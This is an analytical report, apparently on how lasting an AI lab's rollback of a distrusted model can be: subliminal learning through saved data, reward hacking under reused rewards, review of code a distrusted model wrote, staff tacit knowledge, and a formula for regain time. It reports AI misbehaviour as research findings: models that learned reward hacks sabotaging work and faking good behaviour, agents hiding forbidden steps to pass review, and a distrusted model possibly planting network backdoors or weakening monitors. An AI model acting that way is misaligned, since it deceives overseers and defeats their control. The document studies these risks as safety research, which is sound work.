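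*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested, and reports a method that detects and blocks it without making the student worse at the task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes liminal training, a modified training procedure that suppressed the trait and preserved much of the intended learning. Both studies tested animal preferences, so it isn't clear that these defenses would stop something like deception.

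Rewording the data is a less certain remedy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording destroyed the signal, but in the experiments on liminal training, reworded data still passed on the trait in many cases. Having the distrusted model reword the data does not help. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases of other text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points, and still rose by 18.1 points when the text contradicted that preference.

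A lab may not need any of these methods if it trains on text written by people, distills into an unrelated base model, or follows the saved answers with training on good examples. Askin and colleagues found that training on almost any kind of aligned answer reduced their models' misalignment to close to zero on the same tests, whatever harmful material had caused it. Human-written text is safer only if the distrusted model is not otherwise involved in the training. When misaligned teachers supplied probabilities for the published solutions to mathematics problems, the students still gave harmful answers 21.8 percent of the time.

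There seems to be no documented case of a fault returning through saved data after a real rollback. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the teacher a strong trait, then trained the student on little besides the teacher's outputs. A lab would normally mix such outputs with much other data, so the fault seems more likely to return in a weakened form than in full, though it would then be harder to notice.

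### Faults that an unchanged reward recreates

Clean data won't help if the fault came from the training setup and the lab reuses that setup. In reinforcement learning, the usual cause is a reward that a model can earn without doing what its developers intended. Earning a reward this way is called reward hacking. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to hack real programming tasks went on to sabotage work and fake good behavior.

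Such results can recur when researchers retrain a model after a rollback, because this amounts to another run of the same training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports four or five separate runs in each setting, and on average the models became more misaligned when they could hack the reward. Repairing the tasks so that hacking no longer worked reduced the misalignment. So did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that using it doesn't teach the model to break rules.

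Saved data and a faulty reward can also make each other's effects worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models fine-tuned on data that included reward hacking hacked far more during later reinforcement learning, and also hacked on new kinds of task. Even a few bad examples among the saved answers could therefore have a disproportionate effect.

Finding every fault in the rewards takes a lot of work. The developers of Avalon-M1 audited their training tasks before they began, and still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code during the run. One public set of programming tasks revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct solution in the project's history. Many loopholes go unnoticed until a capable model finds them. A restored model may train without trouble at first, but once it becomes as skilled as the later version, it may find the same loopholes.

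OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest example from a commercial lab, in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The 2.5 percent of responses that used this personality contained two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers that didn't use the personality, and the models' answers then became training data for later models.

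OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. This was ordinary imitation, not subliminal learning, because the data contained the words themselves. A word search can remove mentions of goblins from a dataset, but it can't find every dishonest answer.

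### Code written by a distrusted model

Software is a more direct risk than data, because it can do harm as soon as someone runs it. A model that was working against its developers might have left itself a way into the network, weakened a monitoring program, or changed the training code so that its successors share its aims. Ordinary tests are poor protection, because they check that a program does what it should and may not reveal what else it does.

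The lab would normally have its best model do the review, but it no longer trusts that model. The restored model may not understand its successor's code, and people read slowly. If there are ten planted flaws, even a reviewer that catches each one 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of catching them all.

The lab can reduce the amount of code it has to review by restoring older versions of programs that work well enough without the distrusted model's changes. Its version history should show which changes those are. For the rest, it makes sense to start with the code that trains, grades and monitors models or controls access to their weights. A short method, such as the few dozen lines of pseudocode from Wen and colleagues' project, is easy for a person to check and rewrite from scratch. Any work the distrusted model did on training its own replacement needs the closest scrutiny.

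## What the staff know and whether it can be lost

A lab that throws out suspect data and code still employs the people who worked with them. Some of what they know was never in a file, so nobody can delete it. But people forget and change jobs, so this knowledge may not last as long as a dataset on a disk.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers toward the fall, and stays upright if the path curves by about

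κ = g·θ/v²,

where κ is the curvature, θ the angle of lean, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it doesn't help a beginner to ride.

Science depends on skills of this kind too. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how a new gas laser, the TEA laser, spread between laboratories. It works at atmospheric pressure, where an electric discharge usually collapses into a spark. A Canadian defense laboratory announced it in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000. Several scientists had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins found none who had succeeded. Those who got one working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

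In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. The laser's circuit diagram shows a wire between a large capacitor and the upper electrode. Anyone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but then the wire is too long and the laser doesn't work. Visitors to a working laser would have seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

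The people who had built the lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One builder had four mutually contradictory theories of how his laser worked. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be very precise. A British group found them impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks that sharing the news that rough electrodes worked would have saved perhaps six months.

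Secrecy explains some of these failures. Many scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that published articles never contained enough information for anyone to repeat the work. Fuller instructions might have been enough. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings and part numbers, but the first laboratory he knew to be following it began by telephoning the people who wrote it.

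Anyone who had already built the simplest version of the laser could build another in a few days. This is the most relevant finding for a lab that has reverted a model, because its staff have likewise trained the model before and can ask each other about whatever the records omit.

### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

If some essential knowledge exists only in people, a technology could disappear when those people stop practicing it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made this argument about the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would be left to teach the necessary skills. People could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents and diagrams.

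Their first piece of evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, described in the version reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). The physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943, and some thought the rest would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had expected to buy a gun from the military that could fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun was suitable, so they had to design one. Plutonium from reactors then turned out to behave differently from the tiny samples they had tested, so they needed a second design that compressed the plutonium with explosives. Their early work on compression was too mathematical, and much of their physical understanding of it came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor,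 an experienced British physicist.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories about how they worked. Finally, they looked at how the bomb spread. The Soviet and British programs both began by trying to reproduce an American design but had to reinvent much of it.

The Los Alamos story proves less than it seems to. Much of what the laboratory learned, such as the behavior of reactor plutonium, can be written in a textbook, and later programs didn't have to rediscover it. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit three further weaknesses: earlier programs have shown roughly how hard it is to build a bomb, civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work keep some of the relevant skills alive, and there may be a simpler way to make a crude bomb.

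Others have tested the argument more directly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment of the 1960s in which three young physicists with no weapons experience used unclassified sources to design a bomb that experts considered workable. But they never had to build it, and the argument about tacit knowledge is mostly about building. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* covers a program that built its equipment without all the necessary know-how and found what was missing by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

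Uninventing an AI model would be harder still. A computer can run a training script exactly as written, whereas building a bomb from a drawing takes skilled people. After a rollback, the lab's researchers also go on training models, much as nuclear engineers would go on running power stations in MacKenzie and Spinardi's example, and most of what they practice also applies to the model they gave up. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of lasting disarmament, alongside the dismantling of materials, skills and institutions. An AI lab that reverts a model normally leaves all of these in place.

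### Fogbank

The United States once had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, when officials decided in 2000 to start again, the agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had lost almost all its knowledge of the process.

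Production succeeded in the spring of 2008. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), puts the cost of fixing the production problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was a year late.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to forgetting. GAO had said elsewhere that the NNSA kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the experts had left. The NNSA rejected this in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that it never lost the recipe, and that the departure of experienced staff had only complicated building a new plant. The Center takes GAO's report as evidence of bad management. The agency had known that Fogbank was one of the riskiest parts of the project and had planned to practice in an existing pilot plant, but didn't use it as planned.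 It also opened the new plant about a year late. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argues that the agency only had to make Fogbank a priority. So lost knowledge probably accounts for closer to one year than to all eight years between the decision and successful production.

One cause of the trouble would have arisen even if everyone had stayed. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, the Los Alamos laboratory's account, explains that one of the original ingredients contained an impurity that the process needed. The original workers didn't know this, and the modern plant removed the impurity. An AI lab may also depend on something in its data or code that nobody has recognized as important, but the lab will still have it as long as it keeps the data and code.

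### How fast organizations forget

Economists have measured forgetting in factories, where workers get faster with experience. They treat experience as a stock that each month's production adds to and time wears away:

K_t = λ·K_{t−1} + q_t,

where K_t is the stock in month t, q_t is that month's output and λ is the share of the old stock that survives the month. If production stops, q is zero and the share left after n months is λⁿ.

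Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, estimated λ for the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Their figure was about 0.75, which means that the yards lost a quarter of their experience every month. After six months without production, a yard would have

0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent of its experience left. Thompson (2007) reexamined the same program in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found a much lower rate, around 4 to 6 percent a month. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the TriStar airliner, where the labor needed for each plane rose again after output fell. He estimated a loss of about 39 percent a year, or 4 percent a month.

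In many factories, each doubling of experience (K) cuts the labor per unit by about 20 percent, so labor per unit is proportional to K^(−0.32). Under this rule, losing half the experience raises labor per unit by about 25 percent rather than doubling it. The last column of the table uses the rule to show how much more labor the first unit after a six-month stop would need.

| Estimate | Monthly loss | Experience left after six months | Extra labor needed |
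|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships | 25% | 18% | 74% |
| Thompson, ships (midpoint) | 5% | 74% | 10% |
| Benkard, aircraft | 4% | 78% | 8% |

The two lower estimates agree well, and they seem more plausible for an AI lab than the first. Even they may be too high, because wartime shipyards hired huge numbers of inexperienced people, while a lab that reverts a model can keep the same researchers working on similar problems. But AI researchers change employers often, and a small team may lose most of what it knows about one method when two people leave. Nobody has estimated λ for an AI lab.

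Waiting for the staff to lose their experience is a slow way to make a rollback permanent. At a loss of 4 or 5 percent a month, they would still have more than half of it after a year, and by then general progress in the field would probably have made the lost capability easier to rebuild.

### The team that left OpenAI

The founding of Anthropic is a fairly good natural experiment in what people can rebuild from memory. At the end of 2020, OpenAI announced that its research director, Dario Amodei, was leaving. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic early in 2021. The founders included Tom Brown, who was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and others who had studied how models improve with scale. They didn't have GPT-3's weights, and they had to raise money, find computing power and write their own training code.

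The six-month figure that circulates online for how long they took to match GPT-3 is one commenter's guess. The earliest good evidence is Anthropic's December 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which reports experiments on a model with 52 billion weights. That is less than a third of GPT-3's size, and the paper doesn't establish that the two were equally capable. Independent evidence came in November 2022 from a Stanford paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. In its tests, an Anthropic model of the same size as the 2021 one was more accurate overall than the original GPT-3, though Anthropic had given it further training that GPT-3 lacked.

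The founders therefore had a large language model of their own within about eleven months, and probably sooner, because the December paper describes many experiments on the finished model. They may or may not have matched GPT-3 by then. Eleven months is also a poor guide to how long the technical work took, since they were setting up a company at the same time, which a lab that reverts its own model doesn't have to do.

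It is hard to tell how much their experience helped, because everyone could read the GPT-3 paper. Meta's OPT-175B team had the paper but not the people who wrote it. Their model came close to GPT-3 on published tests, but many people later found it noticeably worse at useful tasks. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, fell well short of GPT-3, but their largest model used only about a sixth as much computation, so a shortage of machines may explain the gap. One researcher at an AI company thought that a team learning to build such a model from scratch might use ten times as much computing power on experiments as on the final training run. If so, people who have done it before could save a lab a great deal of computing power by knowing which experiments to skip.

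### When AI systems did the research

Anthropic's founders could take their knowledge with them because they had done the work themselves. People who hand their research to AI agents may never acquire that kind of knowledge. If so, the lab could lose some understanding when it reverts the model that a human team would have kept.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner show that agents can produce work faster than their supervisors can review it. They chose ten faults, such as deception and flattery, and asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways to train each one out of a small model. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and across all ten faults the agents proposed about 1,660 methods. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take one person 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

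Chen and colleagues deal with this by making the agents write everything down, which gives them more thorough documentation than the TEA laser scientists ever had. Before training a model, an agent must write a short paper covering the reasons for the method, related work, the data and the settings. An AI monitor compares the paper with the code and rejects the paper if it omits anything needed to repeat the run. The agents share their results and code, as in Wen and colleagues' project, and each also keeps a file of what it has tried and how well it scored.

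The agents themselves depend on these records. They begin each attempt in a fresh session, and their weights don't change during the project, so they can't build up unwritten experience as a person would. An agent has to write what it learns to a file, or the next session won't have it. Reverting Opus 4.8 would therefore leave the project's findings intact. But if the lab has trained a newer model on records of earlier research, that model may have learned things from them that no single document states, and a rollback would remove that knowledge.

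Even complete records can be misleading. An agent writes its paper before it sees any results, so that it can't invent a convenient explanation afterward. The paper records why the agent expected the method to work, which may not be why it works. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including cases where an agent hid a forbidden step to get its method past the review. They excluded these runs, but an undetected case would leave the staff with a false account of a method that appeared to work.

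A good record also doesn't prove that anyone understands it. Few studies have directly measured how well researchers understand the methods their agents find, and the nearest evidence comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz immediately afterward, those with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. People who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better than those who let it write the code. Most of the participants were junior and the task was short, so experienced researchers might lose less understanding, or they might lose more because a research project contains far more to delegate.

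Recovery may not be much harder when staff understand little of the work, at least for problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the agents' best methods beat those ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while the researchers could not. But the results still suggest that another capable model could take over much of the work without help from anyone who remembered the first attempt.

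Chen and colleagues also tried something close to a recovery after a rollback. They had Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored close to Anthropic's released version on the ten faults. The experiment tested only whether agents could correct known faults, so it doesn't show that they could restore a lost research capability.

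A lab can test how much its staff have absorbed by picking several of the agents' most useful methods and asking the researchers responsible to explain each one, then rebuild it using the restored model but not the records. If they succeed, deleting the records will delay them only briefly. A method they can't rebuild exists only in the files and perhaps in the later model's weights, so the lab could lose it.

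## Estimating how long a lab needs to regain the capability

When the records of a method are gone and nobody on the staff can rebuild it from memory, the lab has to find it again. It also has to get its training systems running and repeat the training. A simple formula adds up these three delays. It is this report's own illustration, not a published model:

T = a + L/g + (1 − k)·S/s

T is the regain time in days. The other letters stand for:

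- a, the delay before training restarts
- L, the length of the lost training
- g, the gain in efficiency since that training
- S, the time the lab originally spent searching for its methods
- k, the share of its findings that the lab has kept, weighted by how long each took to find
- s, the speed of research after the rollback, where 1 is the speed before it

Suppose the restart takes 14 days, the lost training took 60, the search took 300, and research now runs at 30 percent of its old speed. If the lab's methods have become twice as efficient and it has kept every finding, then T = 14 + 30 + 0 = 44 days. If it has lost a tenth of its findings, T = 14 + 30 + 0.1 × 300/0.3 = 144 days. If it has lost all its findings and the gain in efficiency, T = 14 + 60 + 1,000 = 1,074 days, or almost three years.

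### Why small losses of knowledge cost so much

The missing tenth of the findings took 30 days to find the first time. At 30 percent of the old speed, it takes 100 days, more than twice as long as the restart and the retraining together. Each percent of the findings takes 3 days to find at the old speed and 10 days at the new one, so losing 3 percent adds as much time as the whole retraining run. The slowdown affects only the search, because a finished training script runs just as fast whichever model the researchers use.

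Because k is weighted by search time, it depends little on the number of files. An insight that took a month to find accounts for a tenth of S even if it fits on one line, as the core of Muon does. A hundred routine scripts might hardly change k. Memories of dead ends also count toward k, because they shorten the second search.

The formula overestimates the regain time in one respect, because it keeps s fixed until the end. A lab that recovers some of its methods can train a somewhat better model and use it to look for the rest. If s rises steadily from 0.3 to 1 during the search, each day of original searching takes ln(1/0.3)/0.7 ≈ 1.7 days to repeat instead of 3.3. The regain time is then about 96 days if the lab lost a tenth of its findings, and about 590 days if it kept nothing.

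### Restarting and retraining

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest a value for *a*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models while the company tightened security and monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, four weeks after the company first shut down part of its training system. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, well under the two-month limit given earlier. OpenAI didn't disclose until October 23 that training had resumed on October 1.

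In both cases the company wanted to resume. A lab that wants to stay away from a capability can pause for as long as it likes, so the length of the pause reflects its resolve more than its technical difficulties.

The lab can also keep searching while it waits. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra models on August 7. Within a week, the processors assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A lab that uses the restart delay for experiments will finish somewhat sooner than the formula predicts.

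L depends on what the lab has to repeat. Post-training K2-Horizon took about two weeks, and training OPT-175B took about two months. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days. Sixty days is therefore a plausible length for a substantial run but short for the largest ones. New safeguards may also lengthen the second attempt. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

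A g of 2 is optimistic if the lost model is new. At the two- to threefold yearly improvement discussed earlier, efficiency takes eight to twelve months to double. Unless automated research has sped up progress a lot, a lab that gives up last month's model should assume g is close to 1, which raises the estimate from 44 days to 74.

More chips, like better methods, can shorten retraining. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. With four times as many chips as it used for the original run, a lab could in principle cut 30 days of retraining to about a week, if the run can use them all. This helps most with an old model, because a lab that gives up its newest model still has roughly the same number of chips that trained it.

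### How much searching lies behind a finished model

No lab has published S for any of its models, but spending on computing gives a rough idea of it. Denain and Wu, whose figures for OpenAI and MiniMax were cited in the discussion of distillation, compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on research computing. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Z.ai, had disclosed that total when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, each over a year.

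Denain and Wu then estimated how many operations each released model's training had needed and converted them to dollars:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per processor-hour.

Utilization is the share of a processor's peak speed that training achieves. The calculation assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour, and its 50,000 runs used different values for the uncertain inputs. Because companies pay for research before they release a model, the calculation matched each year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

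If final runs account for a share f of the spending, and the rest of the research used as many chips at a time as the final run, then S = L × (1 − f)/f. The table applies this formula to a 60-day run.

| Company | Final runs' share of research computing | Implied S (days) | Regain time with a tenth of findings lost (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 565 | 232 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 428 | 187 |
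| MiniMax | 22.6% | 205 | 112 |

The 300 days in the example correspond to a share of about 17 percent, between Z.ai and MiniMax.

These implied values of S are probably too high for any single capability. The spending that didn't go to final runs also paid for synthetic data, models that the companies never released, and basic research that may only help later models. A lab trying to regain one capability could skip much of this. But the calculation leaves out time that researchers spent thinking or writing code while the chips were running other work.

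The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The share without the Hailuo models, given earlier, is too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't also subtract the research behind those models from the total. Their article also gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At the lower range, final runs would cost more and make up a larger share.

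Denain and Wu warn that dollars spent don't translate directly into operations performed, since processors are idle more often during experiments than in a final run. This matters less for the regain time, because days lost to debugging or failed jobs still count toward it.

The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's earlier analysis of press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training in 2024 and $1 billion for research, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years." Epoch AI took this to mean two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8 percent. The documents date from September 2024, so their fourth-quarter figures were projections. TechSpot has since reported that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on all research and development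 that year. Even if all of that had gone to computing, the share would be about 6 percent.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) guesses that OpenAI used 40 percent of its computing power in 2024 for training runs, 20 percent for synthetic data, 4 percent for experiments and 1 percent for running AI research assistants. The last three add up to 25 percent, less than the share for training runs, so S would be about 38 days instead of 300. If a tenth of the findings were lost, regaining the capability would take 57 days.

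The estimates may differ partly because of definitions, since Dean's 40 percent seems to include large runs that didn't lead directly to a released model. Dean also calls this breakdown a best guess. Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight because it starts from reported spending, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about S.

### How much research slows down

The estimate is just as sensitive to s. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent did as much research in a day as a person, losing all the agents would reduce research to 1/(1 + 3.1), or 24 percent of its former speed.

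That is too pessimistic for an ordinary rollback, because the lab still has the earlier model. An agent's day is also worth less than a person's. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the speedup falls from 70-fold to 20-fold, which gives an s of 0.29.

Computing power also limits research. Suppose that before the rollback, researchers and agents spent half of the search waiting for experiments to finish. A weaker model slows the other half to 30 percent of its old speed but leaves the waiting unchanged, so

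s = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.46.

If a tenth of the findings are lost, the regain time falls from 144 days to 109. This limit matters more in a highly automated lab. As its agents think and write code faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the search, so the lab loses less by going back to slower agents. The 0.3 in the example therefore describes a severe slowdown.

### What GPT-3's replication cost

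Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3 looks like a good test of how much cheaper it is to repeat a result than to achieve it first. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, gives these estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Computing cost | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
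| Total, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |

The total for OPT-175B is about an eighth of GPT-3's, but better chips explain much of the difference. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 used for GPT-3 and cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported reaching 47 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, compared with 21 percent for GPT-3, although the two figures may not have been measured in the same way.

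The totals can't be used to estimate how much searching Meta avoided, because Cottier didn't measure the cost of experiments. He assumed that a whole project costs about three times as much as its final run, with a range of two to five, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. If that multiple is right, S would be twice L, or 120 days in the example, and a lab that lost a tenth of the findings would need 84 days to regain the capability.

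Some of the $43 million difference also comes from OPT-175B being a weaker model than GPT-3. Cottier first judged the two equal, but in January 2023 he added that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable.

The study is more useful on how experience substitutes for computing power. Cottier thought only the top three to seven labs had the people and machines to replicate GPT-3 on a total budget of about $2 million. He thought a group with about $10 million could afford more failures and less efficient training, and would need only about four people with two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion weights. The uncertainty ranges for the two budgets overlap, so the fivefold difference is very rough. A lab that reverts its own model keeps its experienced staff, and the formula counts their experience as part of k.

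### The lag of open-weight models

Companies that publish their models' weights usually trail the leading closed labs, and the time they take to catch up offers an outside comparison. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and used an index that combines many tests to find the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

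This is a generous standard, because an open model had to come out ahead in only 5 percent of the resampled comparisons. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. *How far behind are open models* reports a larger gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, and four to six months on public ones. The difference suggests that some developers train their models to do well on public tests. But outsiders sometimes run open models through services that degrade their performance, which would make the private gap look larger than it is.

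In the example, a lab that regains the capability in four months has kept about 92 percent of the findings, and one that takes nine months has kept about 77 percent. Neither should be treated as a limit for a lab that repeats its own work.

Such a lab could easily be faster. It has its own code, data and staff, while a follower has to work out methods that the leader hasn't published. Followers may also be short of chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. Epoch AI also measures the lag from one release to another, so it includes the time a follower spends preparing its model for release. A lab that only wants the capability back for its own use can skip that step.

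The lab could also be slower. Followers start work before the leader releases its model. DeepSeek, for example, published the algorithm behind R1 seven months before o1 appeared. The lag doesn't include this earlier work, but a lab that has deleted its methods would have to repeat it. A follower can also train on the answers of a frontier model that is still running, while the lab may have deleted both its model and the saved answers. Transformer points out that nobody knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, comes from distillation. A follower also usually doesn't have to give up its best research agents first.

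If the lab kept nothing, it might not need to finish its own search. An open-weight model with the capability would probably appear long before the 1,074 days were over, and the lab could download it.

### How far back the lab goes

The further back a lab reverts, the more training it must repeat and, if it also discards the findings from that period, the more searching. The next table keeps S at five times L and uses the same restart delay and research speed as the example. The efficiency gain is 2, except in the last column, where the lab has lost it.

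| What the lab has to repeat | L (days) | All findings kept (days) | A tenth lost (days) | Nothing kept (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 14 | 21 | 44 | 261 |
| The run in the example | 60 | 44 | 144 | 1,074 |
| A long run from the beginning | 120 | 74 | 274 | 2,134 |

A lab that keeps its findings regains the capability within three months in every case. After a short reversion, most of the recovery time is the restart delay. Saved answers could shorten the recovery further, since DeepSeek's fine-tuning on its collection probably took only hours.

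OpenAI seems to have chosen a short reversion for GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. That would match the table's first row.

A lab can train from one checkpoint while its researchers use a different model. In the *AI 2027* rollback, for example, the restarted Agent-3 determines s, while the return to Agent-2's pretraining determines L. A lab can therefore go far back to remove a fault without slowing its research as much as it would if its researchers also had to use the older model. If they do have to use it, both terms grow, and the search term usually grows more.

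### Which measurement would help most

Changing one input at a time in the 144-day example shows which unknown matters most. Most of the ranges below come from the evidence above, but the range for k is a guess because nobody has measured k for a real lab.

| Input | Range | Regain time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart delay, a | 11 to 29 days | 141 to 159 |
| Efficiency gain, g | 3 to 1.5 | 134 to 154 |
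| Length of lost training, L | 14 to 165 days | 121 to 197 |
| Research speed, s | 1 to 0.3 | 74 to 144 |
| Original search time, S | 38 to 565 days | 57 to 232 |
| Share of findings kept, k | 100 to 80 percent | 44 to 244 |

The share of findings kept affects the estimate most, even though its range is fairly narrow. A lab knows L exactly and can look up much of S in its logs. But it can't find k by counting files, because it doesn't know how hard each missing piece will be to replace.

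The lab could measure how much time losing its training scripts would add by rehearsing a rebuild on a small model. One team, made up of people who hadn't worked on the original, would get the restored model and the complete records. A second team would get everything except the training scripts. The extra time the second team needs is (1 − k)·S/s for those scripts, so the lab wouldn't have to know k, S and s separately. It would need several teams of each kind, since some are better than others. A small rebuild might also miss problems that appear only at full size.

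Another team, also without the scripts but made up of people who had worked on the original, would show how many of those extra days a lab can save by relying on what its staff remember.

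## What would have to be deleted or sealed besides the weights

Deleting the training scripts delays a lab only until its staff rewrite them, so a lasting rollback also requires dealing with the other carriers. The lab can delete a carrier, seal it so that only certain people can open it under agreed conditions, or leave it in place and promise not to use it.

### Options for each carrier

| Carrier | Strongest practical measure | Main cost | How someone could check |
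|---|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints and derivatives | Delete | Nobody can study the model again | Inspect all known storage |
| Saved answers and other synthetic data | Delete | Other models that use the data lose it too | Search storage for known files |
| Training environments and graders | Delete, or seal those that safety tests need | Building them again | Search storage, read access logs |
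| Training code and scaffolds | Restore older versions | Lost fixes and features across the company | Compare running code with the version history |
| Agents' stored memory | Restore an earlier snapshot | Harmless notes go too | Compare with the snapshot |
| Records of experiments | Seal | Slower research | Read access logs |
| Short methods | Leave unused | More computing power for every later run | Inspect the training code |
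| Staff skills | Leave unused by moving people to other work | Their labor | Interview them |
| Knowledge that the capability is achievable | None after an announcement | None | Not applicable |

Large files are the easiest to destroy, especially if the lab encrypted them from the start. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, but doesn't affect copies that someone decrypted for use. The lab has to delete all the saved answers, since a thousand were enough to train s1.

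An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is empty. In a method Perito and Tsudik proposed for small devices in 2010, the inspector fills the device's entire memory with random data, then asks for a result that the device can compute only if it still holds all of that data. A correct answer shows that there was no room for anything else. But the inspector can't test a disk they don't know exists. Similarly, in 2014, staff clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, decades after all but two laboratories in the world were supposed to have destroyed or handed over their stocks.

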